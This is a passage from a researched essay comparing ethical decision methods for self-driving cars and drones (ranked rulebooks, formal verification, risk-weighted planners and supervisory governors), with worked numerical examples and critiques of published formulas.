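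The consequentialist has the stronger case when the difference in harm is large, as with the child and the van. When the difference is small or uncertain, the oncoming driver's claim to be left alone seems a good reason to stay in lane. A rulebook could reflect both views by putting harm to people at the top and using fault to choose between trajectories that are about equally harmful. This would fit the hierarchy that Censi and colleagues sketch for a driverless taxi, in which human safety comes first and every other priority is open to discussion. Someone would have to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal.

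### An ethical policy for a drone

In the design by Dennis and others, a software agent compares plans by the abstract principles they would violate. Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate the formal definition in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. An ethical principle, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow the statement φ, such as "no person comes to harm", to become false. An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ is a total order on them. Given any two principles, either one is worse to violate or both are equally bad to violate, whereas a rulebook can leave two rules incomparable.

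The words "cause or allow" remove the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, so a drone violates the same principle whether it steers into someone or lets itself fall on them.

For an emergency landing, Dennis and Fisher use four principles. From worst to least bad to violate, they are: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft itself, and do not damage property. The drone can choose from up to four sites:

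- an empty field, which violates nothing
- an empty public road, where landing may damage critical infrastructure and so violates the property principle
- a field with overhead power lines, where landing may damage infrastructure and objects on the ground, which also violates the property principle
- a field with people in it, which violates the principle against harming people

The drone lands in the empty field if it can. If it can't, it lands on the road or the power lines rather than on the people. But the policy doesn't rank those two options, because each violates only the property principle. A pilot would probably avoid the power lines, since hitting them can bring down the aircraft and cut off a town's electricity, but the policy treats both options simply as risks to property.

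When plans violate several principles, the agent needs a more detailed comparison. It ignores the principles that both plans violate and compares the most serious remaining violation on each side. The plan with the more serious violation is worse, or, if the two are equally serious, the plan with more violations is. In the lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis presents this comparison as an implementation of W. D. Ross's prima facie duties.

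The original study, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, applied this comparison to an unmanned aircraft whose brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. If it turns left, it may damage itself and hit the runway lights; if it turns right, it may damage itself and hit a member of staff; and if it goes straight on, it may hit a crewed aircraft crossing the runway. Both turns risk damage to the aircraft itself, so that risk cancels out, and left ranks above right because hitting a person is worse than hitting lights. Left also ranks above straight on, although it violates two principles rather than one, because colliding with a crewed aircraft is the worst violation.

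Details of the order can be hard to defend or easy to get wrong. In the landing policy, damage to the aircraft is worse than damage to property, so a drone should land on a stranger's greenhouse to save itself. This is hard to defend because the drone's owner accepted the risk of flying and the stranger did not. On the runway, Dennis and colleagues reverse this order and treat damage to the aircraft as less bad than damage to airport equipment. Their text numbers the runway principles from 1 (least bad to violate) to 4 (worst), but the printed program lists the same numbers in reverse. A machine that read the program by the text's convention would drive straight at the crewed aircraft. The reversed numbering is probably just a mistake in the listing, since the paper reports that the agent turns left.

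Dennis and colleagues assume that the drone's ordinary plans are already ethical and comply with the Rules of the Air, the aviation counterpart of traffic law. The drone therefore uses this reasoning only when it has no plan available or its current plan is failing. The agent then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the principles it might violate. The agent compares these plans as part of choosing one, unlike systems in which a separate component, called an ethical governor, blocks unacceptable plans.

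### What formal verification proved

Dennis and Fisher favour ranked principles partly because engineers can verify them formally, that is, prove mathematically that a system meets a specification. They use model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of the agent within a model of its surroundings and tests whether a stated property holds in each run. Dennis's slides describe three such checks on the aircraft.

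In one check, the plans had no content, and the model checker tried every combination of violated principles. The agent always chose the least unethical plan. With four principles, a plan can have 16 different sets of violations, so three plans give 4,096 combinations, too many for a test pilot to work through. Another check fixed the landing sites and their consequences and varied which sites were available. The aircraft landed on a road only when it had no field to land in. The remaining check varied whether each plan succeeded when the aircraft tried it, and the agent again chose the least unethical option.

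In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) prove that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". The proof covers the choice among labelled plans, but not whether the labels are correct or whether the planner has found all the good options. In the original prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. A drone in service would have to detect people for itself, perhaps using a vision-language model, and the proof would still hold if the drone missed them.

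The proof also does not show that the order of principles is right. Dennis and Fisher make this point about a related robot that followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They had verified that it obeyed its ranking, but not that the ranking matched the values of the people affected. The landing check goes a little further, because it compares the drone's behaviour with a result its designers wanted. But the designers supplied both the ranking and the expected result, so the check can reveal an inconsistency between the two but not a mistake common to both.

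Dennis and Fisher argue that it is not enough to have the people affected read the principles and approve them. Their example is a smart home that they programmed to evacuate its occupants in a fire. Its rules followed the doctrine of double effect, under which a bad consequence may never be the means to a good one. Having the lights on counted as slightly bad (−1) because it uses electricity, and people being safe counted as very good (+10). At night, people needed the lights to see their way out. This made the lights a bad means to a good end, so the home did not evacuate anyone. Each rule looked harmless on its own, and someone approving them could easily have missed this result. Checking whole scenarios is more likely to expose this kind of error.

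Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, objects that the drone verification assumes a single context, foreseen by the designers, and a single applicable plan. The objection is mistaken about the plan, since the agent's purpose is to compare plans. It is partly right about the context, because although the agent has a different policy for each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, its designers listed those phases in advance. If something happened that fitted none of them, the proof would not show whether the policy in force was suitable.

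### Small violations of important rules

If a strict ranking puts avoiding injury above avoiding delay, no amount of time saved, for any number of passengers, can justify an injury. This is an attractive property that no weighted sum shares, but it also means that even a tiny violation of a more important rule outweighs any violation of a less important one.

If the rulebook that ranks clearance above lane keeping requires a gap of 1.5 metres, a car that could pass a cyclist within its lane at 1.49 metres would cross the line to gain a centimetre. With the order reversed, the car would pass at 20 centimetres rather than put one wheel over the line. Most drivers would reject both choices, and no order of these two rules avoids both. The choice should depend on how badly the car would break each rule, which a weighted sum can take into account.

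The drone's policy is even cruder, because Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a principle, not to what degree. A bruise therefore counts the same as a death. Ross's theory requires a limit on how far the drone breaches an overridden duty, which a graded rulebook can set but this policy cannot.

Graded scores cause a different problem at the top of the list. Every trajectory carries some small chance of a collision, and two trajectories almost never carry exactly the same chance. If the top rule measures that chance precisely, the rules below it almost never affect the choice, and the car drives slowly behind every cyclist because passing would be slightly riskier.

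One solution is to give a rule a threshold and treat all scores below it as equally acceptable. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, does this for every rule. If a trajectory τ has risk ρ(τ) under some rule and the threshold is γ, the rule's score becomes:

score = max(ρ(τ) − γ, 0)

Once two trajectories are both below the collision threshold, the next rule can decide between them. A small difference in danger can still override all the lower rules if it puts one trajectory just above the threshold and the other just below it. Below the threshold, the collision rule doesn't favor the safer trajectory, even when that trajectory is no worse under any other rule. A designer could correct this by repeating the collision rule, without a threshold, at the bottom of the rulebook.

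### Uncertain outcomes

The original rulebook compares complete outcomes, as an investigator might after a crash, but a planner has to choose before it knows what other people will do. The drone's policy does not resolve this problem. If a garden has a 1% chance of containing someone and a busy road a 90% chance, a planner that labels both as risking harm to people treats them as equally bad. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) acknowledge that it is unclear how far such labels should record the severity and uncertainty of the harm, and Dennis's later slides list risk and uncertainty as a question for future work.

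Wongpiromsarn, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, addresses uncertainty by giving each rule a risk measure, which reduces the range of possible scores to a single number. That number could be the average score (the familiar probability multiplied by harm), the worst possible score, or something in between. In Wongpiromsarn's main example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of them steps into the road whatever the car does. Slowing down makes it more likely that someone steps out, because others might take it as an invitation to cross. An incident in Romania prompted the example, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving to avoid a person who had fallen into the road.

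The car has four options. If it keeps its speed and lane, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting someone at 15 m/s. If it slows gently, the chance rises to 1 in 100, but the impact speed falls to about 13 m/s. If it brakes hard, it stops in time but holds up traffic and jolts its passengers. If it keeps its speed but moves one metre sideways, it misses anyone who steps out but leaves its lane. Avoiding pedestrians is the top rule, and lane keeping comes second. Traffic flow and comfort rank below both and are not ranked against each other.

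The collision rule scores a crash by the square of the impact speed, which is 225 at 15 m/s and 175 after gentle slowing. Keeping speed has a much better average score than slowing gently (0.225 against 1.75), because it makes a collision ten times less likely. In the worst case, slowing is better (175 against 225). A common compromise is to average only the worst outcomes. Keeping speed is far better over the worst 1% of cases (22.5 against 175), but slowing is better over the worst 0.1% (175 against 225). People who agree that safety comes first can therefore still disagree about whether the car should slow down.

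With suitable settings, any of the four trajectories can come out best:

| What the collision rule accepts | Departure from lane accepted | Best trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| A chance of collision up to 1 in 1,000 | less than 1 metre | Keep speed and lane |
| Only a smaller chance than that | less than 1 metre | Brake to a stop |
| Only a smaller chance than that | 1 metre or more | Move sideways |
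| A worst-case impact at 13.3 m/s but not at 15 m/s | less than 1 metre | Slow gently |

The priority order is the same in every row, so an inspector who saw only the ranking, with pedestrian safety at the top, could not tell which of the four the car would choose. The last setting is also hard to defend because an impact at 13.3 m/s (48 km/h) can easily kill a pedestrian. In this example, the thresholds and risk measures determine how much danger the pedestrians face. The probabilities are illustrative, and a real planner would have to estimate them, which adds another source of error.

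### Planning with rulebooks

A rulebook may leave two rules unranked. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of the safety of property and the safety of animals, whereas the drone's policy puts animals first. The difference is smaller in practice than it looks, because the car's planner needs a total order before the car drives, and Censi and colleagues have developers resolve the remaining ambiguities to produce one. Any trajectory that is best under the total order is also best under the partial one, but the developers may have settled a moral question that the people who wrote the rulebook deliberately left open.

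The remaining difficulty is computational. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, proposes an algorithm that works down the completed list of rules. At each rule, it keeps all the driving policies that meet the threshold or, if none do, those that exceed it by the least. To avoid testing every policy, it divides the range of possible policies into boxes, tests the centre of each box, and calculates how good or bad any other policy in the box could be. It discards boxes that cannot contain the best policy, splits the rest, and repeats. Engineers can stop it at any time and get a policy and a guaranteed limit on how far that policy is from the best at each level. The guarantee requires a known limit on how quickly risk can change as the policy changes. This may be hard to establish in real traffic, because a slightly later lane change can turn a near miss into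 a crash.

Researchers have also recently sought faster or more exact planners. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses rulebooks in model predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines lexicographic ordering with a formal language for rules about how signals change over time.

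How far ahead the planner looks can matter as much as how it ranks the rules. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner that looks only a short way ahead complies with every rule until the car is close to the sign. By then the car has no room to finish overtaking or to drop back, so it has to break a rule, and the ranking would determine which one. A planner that responds as soon as the sensors detect the sign can return the car to its lane in time, without breaking any rule.

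Someone still has to choose the order of the rules. Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after public debate, not from engineers. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing self-driving software, fits the order to annotators' stated preferences between trajectories. It arranges rules in groups, so that users can change a few group priorities, for instance when an emergency vehicle is involved, without comparing every pair of rules. Its algorithm then swaps priorities between groups until the rulebook agrees with the annotators as closely as possible. The resulting order can reproduce their choices, but if they prefer a car that passes cyclists too closely, the fitted rulebook will rank that car higher too.

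## Weighing risks to different people

A vehicle that ranks human safety first must still decide how to divide danger between people. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Driving closer to the cyclist increases the danger to the cyclist, while driving closer to the truck increases the danger to the car's own passengers. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour the passengers, since people tend to prefer a car that protects them first.

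*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) proposed a planner meant to divide risk more fairly among road users. The planner calculates each road user's risk separately and combines these risks in a weighted sum. It came from a joint project of engineers and ethicists at the Technical University of Munich. Geisslinger's dissertation, from the same project, explains the planner more fully and corrects one of its formulas.

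### From trajectories to risks

The planner goes through four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds and calculates the risk that each one imposes on each road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity.
3. It calculates a cost for every trajectory in the highest level that is not empty.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost, which the car follows until the next cycle.

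The planner estimates the probability of a collision using a neural network that predicts where each road user will be at every tenth of a second. Each prediction is a two-dimensional bell curve of possible positions, centered on the most likely one. The planner places the car's outline at its planned position for that moment and takes the share of the curve that falls inside as the probability of a collision.

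The probabilities at successive moments are not independent, so adding them up would count the same crash several times. The planner instead takes the highest risk at any moment along the trajectory, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm:

R = maximum over time of (p × H)

This covers uncertainty about where other road users will go but not about what the sensors have detected. The bell curves also extend into places a vehicle could not reach, and Geisslinger notes that this makes the planner underestimate the probability of a collision.

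### How the planner estimates harm

The harm model starts from the change in speed that a collision would cause. For road user A in a collision with road user B, this is:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the two parties' relative speed, and the fraction gives the lighter party the larger share of it. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s.

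A second formula converts the change in speed into harm on a scale from 0 to 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people outside them. c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. H is the probability of an injury of grade 3 ("serious") or higher on a standard medical scale.

In the crash records, collisions on the driver's side were worse, but only because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The researchers made the model symmetrical so that this difference would not bias the planner toward collisions on the passenger's side. The model also leaves out property damage and, in line with German and EU guidelines, personal characteristics such as age and gender.

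Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately do not judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But they make a judgement anyway by choosing a measure that counts all injuries from grade 3 upwards the same. A crash with a 90% chance of a survivable serious injury gets the same H as a crash with a 90% chance of death. Anyone who thinks death is much worse would need a different measure.

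### A limit on acceptable risk

In the second step, the planner checks whether each trajectory is physically possible, whether it avoids collisions, and whether it stays below a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. The limit applies to the risks of all road users. Because the car itself might collide with any of several others, the planner first combines its separate risks R₁, R₂ and so on into one:

combined risk = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…

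If at least one trajectory passes all the checks, the planner scores the passing trajectories on risk, discomfort and lost time combined. If none does, it chooses from the next level down and considers only risk. It can therefore always choose a trajectory, like a planner that uses a rulebook, but it stops trading safety against speed once the situation becomes dangerous. Risk below the limit still counts, so a slightly safer trajectory keeps an advantage that it would lose under a rulebook's threshold.

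Geisslinger demonstrates the limit with a car behind a slow scooter on a rural road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the penalty for driving so far below its target speed outweighs the danger, and the car overtakes. With the limit, R_max, set to one in ten million, the car stays behind the scooter, although nobody has written a rule about overtaking. But if it plans only one second ahead instead of two, it cannot properly assess the danger before it has begun to overtake.

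The researchers do not fix a value for R_max, but they suggest the safety of human drivers as a first benchmark. They point out that authorities already set such limits implicitly, for instance by choosing speed limits. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023), a companion paper by Geisslinger, Trauth and others, tries to derive a figure by comparing autonomous vehicles with other means of transport.

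### Four principles for dividing risk

The cost of risk combines four principles. With n road users, whose risks are R₁ to Rₙ, the planner calculates these quantities for each trajectory:

- Total risk: T = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
- Equality: E = the average difference between two road users' risks, taken over all pairs
- Worst-off: W = (the largest harm H that anyone could suffer)^γ
- Responsibility: D = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, where each r is at least 0 and less than 1

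The cost is then:

risk cost = w_T × T + w_E × E + w_W × W − (w_T / n) × D

The total-risk principle is consequentialist, and the other three correct it in different ways. The equality principle penalizes trajectories that spare most people by putting one person in great danger. The worst-off principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society should be arranged to benefit its least advantaged members. Here it means minimizing the severity of the worst possible injury, however unlikely that injury is. W contains no probabilities, so it would usually be much larger than the other quantities if the exponent γ did not shrink it.

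The equality principle changes the decision in the following example. A car is passing between two cyclists, its own passengers are in no danger, and a collision would cause either cyclist a harm of 0.5. Trajectory A gives each cyclist a 4% chance of a collision, or a risk of 0.02. Trajectory B gives one cyclist a 6% chance, or a risk of 0.03, and the other no risk. Neither cyclist is responsible for the danger, and the worst possible harm is 0.5 on both trajectories, so the choice depends only on total risk and equality.

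| Trajectory | Risks | T | E | Risk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 w_T |
| B | 0 and 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.015 w_T + 0.03 w_E |

B has the lower total risk, but A spreads the risk more equally. The planner chooses B only if the equality weight is less than one sixth of the total-risk weight (0.03 w_E < 0.005 w_T). Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their first simulations, and with those weights the planner chooses A. The dissertation uses the average preferences from an online survey, which are 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. With these weights the planner also chooses A, though narrowly (0.0106 for A against 0.0116 for B, where lower is better). In both cases, it accepts a third more total risk to keep the cyclists' risks equal.

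A large equality weight can make the planner choose a trajectory that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose trajectory C gives the cyclists risks of 0.01 and 0.03. Compared with B, it raises the first cyclist's risk and lowers no one's, but it reduces the difference between the cyclists from 0.03 to 0.02. If the weights are equal, the planner prefers C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. In this planner, the problem arises whenever the equality weight is more than half the total-risk weight, so it affects the first simulations' settings but not the survey's.

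The worst-off principle can also go wrong when used on its own. Geisslinger compares an option in which two people are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5 with one in which each has a 50% chance of suffering a harm of 1. The worst-off principle selects the first because 0.6 is less than 1, although the second has the lower total risk and treats both people equally. He argues that a planner should combine the principles because each goes wrong in some cases. Combining them makes extreme results less likely, but the levelling-down example shows that the planner can still choose an option that helps nobody.

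### Discounting the risk of people who cause danger

The responsibility principle gives less weight to a person's risk if that person helped create the danger. If r is 0.4, the total-risk part of the cost counts 60% of that person's risk. The researchers support this because it seems fair that people who take risks should bear more of them, and because pedestrians might otherwise step in front of self-driving cars on purpose, knowing that the cars will stop.

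To assign responsibility, the planner calculates where each road user could go without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision could happen only outside that area, the road user counts as responsible for it. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a small responsibility as well, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic. The planner also considers the vehicles' positions, since the one behind is usually responsible for a rear-end collision.

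Suppose the second cyclist in the two-cyclist example, who bears all the risk on trajectory B, has swerved out of her lane and has a responsibility of 0.5. The planner now chooses B if the equality weight is below a quarter of the total-risk weight, rather than a sixth. With the survey's weights, it switches from A to B, so her mistake raises her risk from 0.02 to 0.03. This is still milder than a rulebook that ranks fault first, because half of her risk still counts.

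Geisslinger and colleagues claim that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, but the formulas in their preprint do not support this. The cost function subtracts the total-risk term from itself instead of subtracting the responsibility term, which is plainly a misprint. Restoring the responsibility term as the preprint defines it exposes a second error, because the preprint divides total risk by the number of road users but does not divide responsibility. In a scene with ten road users, each person's risk would add a tenth of its value to the cost, while a responsibility of 0.2 would subtract a fifth of that risk, so the planner could lower its cost by putting the responsible person in more danger.

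Geisslinger warns of this danger in the dissertation and prevents it by dividing the responsibility term by n, as in the formula above. Each unit of risk to a person then adds (1 − r) × w_T / n to the cost, which is always positive because r is less than 1.

The correction works for the total-risk and responsibility terms together, but it fails when the equality term is included. Suppose a cyclist with a responsibility of 0.8 has a risk of 0.01 and another cyclist has a risk of 0.03. With the survey's weights, doubling the first cyclist's risk to 0.02 adds 0.00265 to the total-risk cost. The responsibility discount subtracts 0.00212, and the smaller difference between the cyclists' risks subtracts another 0.0012. The overall cost falls by 0.00067 although nobody is any safer. With these weights, raising the lowest-risk person's risk can reduce the overall cost whenever that person's responsibility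 is above about 0.55. The claim is therefore false for the complete cost function. Designers could make it true by first discarding any trajectory that, compared with another on the list, is worse for someone and no better for anyone in risk, comfort or time.

The values of r, which the researchers leave open, are also hard to choose. The sensors cannot distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is fleeing danger. Another driver who seems to swerve for no reason may be avoiding something that the car cannot detect.

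### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic situations. Some reproduce recorded traffic from Europe, the USA and China, and others are dangerous situations that researchers designed by hand. The other road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle. They compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that did not include risk in its calculations.

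In the first simulations, with equal weights, the standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The researchers focused on the 100 highest risks under each planner, since most of the others were near zero. The ethical planner posed a similar risk to its own car as the selfish planner did, but a much lower risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

The dissertation repeats the test with the survey's weights and adds planners that follow a single principle. The table gives the total harm from all simulated crashes. One unit is roughly one expected serious injury.

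| Planner | Own car | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (mixed principles) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Standard (no risk cost) | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

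Including risk at all made the greatest difference, since even the selfish planner caused little more than half as much harm as the standard one. A car that avoids crashes to protect its own passengers also protects the people it would have hit.

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56%. Harm to the car's own passengers rose by 0.51, or 6%, while harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, or 34%. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the car itself, but most of the increase fell on people in other vehicles, not on the passengers who chose a self-driving car. The shift may still be fair, since people in vehicles have more protection.

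The planner that minimised only total risk protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the ethical planner and caused slightly less harm overall. The extra principles therefore made little difference with these weights, partly because the harm model already predicts worse injuries for people outside vehicles, so minimising total risk strongly favours avoiding them. Used alone, the equality principle protected pedestrians and cyclists best, but it increased total harm by a third compared with the ethical planner. The worst-off principle caused nearly as much harm as ignoring risk.

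The limit on acceptable risk affected total harm more than the choice between the ethical and selfish planners did. When Geisslinger added a limit of one in 100,000 to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, and each group's share of it hardly changed. With a stricter limit of one in a million, total harm rose to 12.73. He attributes this increase to the simulation, in which vehicles that never brake can hit a car that slows or stops.

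These results come from few crashes, so small differences between planners may not be meaningful. The scenarios are also much harder than normal traffic. In a 2023 competition on the same platform, the winning planners solved between 36% and 50% of them. Geisslinger did not test the planner in a real car. In most scenarios he could hardly tell the selfish and ethical trajectories apart, though in a few, the positions preferred under different principles were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

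### Risk from other road users' perspectives

Geisslinger's planner calculates everyone's risk from its own car's predictions. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that this is not enough, because road users have different information. A self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may have a good estimate of where both vehicles will be, but the other driver may not know the car is there, so the manoeuvre is much riskier from her perspective.

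They also write that Geisslinger's planner ignores differences in severity, such as between a car and a truck. This is mistaken, because its harm model uses both masses to calculate a separate change in speed for each party. The criticism about information is correct, and Geisslinger lists the same problem among the planner's shortcomings.

Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can switch between three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the risk to the car as the car estimates it. The altruistic setting minimises the risk to other road users, taking into account how well they can predict the car's movements. The collective setting minimises the average of the two. In each case, the planner also tries to keep to its route and target speed.

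The researchers ran it in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest on a US highway or at points where lanes merge. Good models of what other drivers expect do not yet exist, so the researchers set those drivers' uncertainty about the car by hand to low, moderate or high. The egoistic setting does not depend on this uncertainty, so each scenario needed seven runs: one egoistic, three altruistic and three collective.

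Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The altruistic setting had the highest overall risk. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

The settings also changed how the car drove. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, whereas the collective car waited for that vehicle to pass. At a merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the others could predict its movements well, and slowed down to take a larger gap when they could not. Considering other people made little difference to how far the car travelled, as the collective car's average distance was within 2% of the egoistic car's in all three groups of scenarios.

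Tolksdorf and colleagues' results support the claim that a self-driving car can considerably lower other people's estimated risk by accepting slightly more itself. This is narrower than their conclusion that a car must consider each road user's perspective to drive ethically. Similarly, the dissertation's total-risk planner caused 15% less harm to others than the selfish planner and 4% more to its own car. The two studies are comparable because Tolksdorf and colleagues' collective setting also minimises total risk, with no term for equality or for the worst-off.

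The evidence for using other people's perspectives is weaker. The researchers measured the planner's success with the same risk estimates it minimised, and they did not report how many people it would have injured. The other vehicles could not react to the car, so a driver startled by a car in her blind spot could not swerve into someone else or brake. Such reactions are a large part of the manoeuvre's danger, so a simulation with responsive drivers would be a better test.

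### Whether weights hide moral choices

Critics can object that a weighted sum hides moral choices in numbers. In the example of the two cyclists, an equality weight of 0.12 determines whether one of them faces a 6% chance of being hit, even though it looks like a technical setting. Few passengers or pedestrians could work that out from the number, and engineers could change the weight without anyone outside the company noticing.

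The usual reply is that planners without such weights make the same choices less openly. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the IEAI, the Munich institute for AI ethics that took part in the project, makes this point about the distance a car keeps from others. In the simulations, the standard planner had no ethical weights and caused five times as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the ethical one. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) adds that companies have to program these decisions in advance. Written weights at least give people something specific to dispute, and Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the weights and on the maximum acceptable risk.

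The reply is convincing if people can find out what a weight does. The project's public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, helps because anyone can change the settings and rerun all 2,000 scenarios in about two days on a suitable computer. Someone who wants more protection for cyclists can see how much harm a higher equality weight would shift to other people. Worked examples also help, since the levelling-down problem is easier to see in a case with two cyclists than in the formula.

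Some of the moral choices are made outside the weights, so a public debate about the weights alone would not cover them. The harm model counts death and serious injury alike, and the total-risk and equality costs are divided by n, the number of people. Suppose one pedestrian has a risk of 0.02 and one other person nearby has none. If eight more people are standing at a safe distance, the total-risk and equality costs both fall to a fifth of what they were, while the cost of losing time stays the same. The planner therefore becomes more likely to endanger the pedestrian to save time, although her danger has not changed.

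## Checking a planned action before it is carried out

Engineers can add a supervisor, a separate component that checks the planner's proposed actions and can reject or re-rank them. This leaves the planner unchanged, whereas rulebooks and risk weights build moral judgement into it. The approach began with the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues built for armed robots. According to Dennis and Fisher, researchers generally regard it as the first example of explicit ethical reasoning in a machine. In 2025, a group at Delft University of Technology applied a similar design to a car stuck behind a cyclist.

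### What a supervisor does

A supervisor needs one or more proposed actions and a description of the surroundings in terms its rules can use. Dennis and Fisher propose dividing the work between several "evidential reasoners" and an "ethical arbiter". Each evidential reasoner assesses the options for one concern, such as safety, and turns the available information into logical statements or numbers. The arbiter applies the principles to this evidence and sends the result back to the planner. In the solid-line case, one reasoner would estimate how much room each trajectory leaves the cyclist, another would estimate how far each trajectory crosses the line, and the arbiter would work out which trajectories are acceptable.

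Some supervisors compare several possible actions instead of only accepting or rejecting one. Alan Winfield and his colleagues in Bristol built a "consequence engine" for small robots, which simulates each possible action along with the likely movements of nearby people and other robots. It scores each result by how close people come to danger, how close the robot comes to danger, and how near the robot gets to its goal, then picks the action with the best weighted sum. Because the simulation includes other people, the engine can also detect harm from inaction, such as when the robot could intercept someone heading for danger but carries on with its task.

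A machine still has to do something after a supervisor rejects its planned action. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, 2026) describes a supervisor for a simulated robot arm that moves the arm to a preset safe pose if a task's risk score is too high. A car at 50 km/h has no such pose. Stopping in its lane may protect the people ahead but endanger those behind, and a drone without power cannot stop at all. In a dilemma, a supervisor that rejected every action that involved a violation or a risk would leave the vehicle without a plan.

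One solution is for the supervisor to request more options. In the first version of the consequence engine, the robot tested every action on a grid. A later version tested only a few actions suggested by the robot's controller, so the controller's selection already determined part of the moral choice. In 2018, the Bristol researchers were working on a supervisor that could request alternatives when the first suggestions were not good enough. Generating alternatives takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second. The other solution is to accept the least bad option, as the drone landing policy does. The supervisor then needs its own ranking and has to make the same comparisons as a planner with a rulebook.

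A separate supervisor has two main advantages over principles built into the planner. Engineers can add it to an existing planner, even a neural network they cannot inspect. They can also verify it separately, because it can be a short program of explicit rules even if the rest of the vehicle's software is enormous. Its main weakness is that it can only check plans against the information it receives. If it relies on the same cameras and perception software as the planner, it will also miss any pedestrian the planner misses. A supervisor may also reject one proposal after another, whereas a planner that includes the principles can search for acceptable trajectories from the start.

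A supervisor can itself be unreliable. The robot arm's supervisor uses a language model to classify a written description of each task. When its designers tested the model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, it was right about 73% of the time. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. The model also receives no information about the scene in front of the arm, so it would pass a harmless-sounding task even if someone's hand was in the way.

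### Arkin's ethical governor for armed drones

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presents a governor meant to keep an autonomous weapon within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The law of war applies to every armed conflict and protects civilians from attack. It also requires proportionality, so the civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Rules of engagement are a military's own instructions for a particular operation and may be stricter than the law.

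The governor sits between the weapon's planner and its controls. When the planner proposes lethal force, the governor takes these steps:

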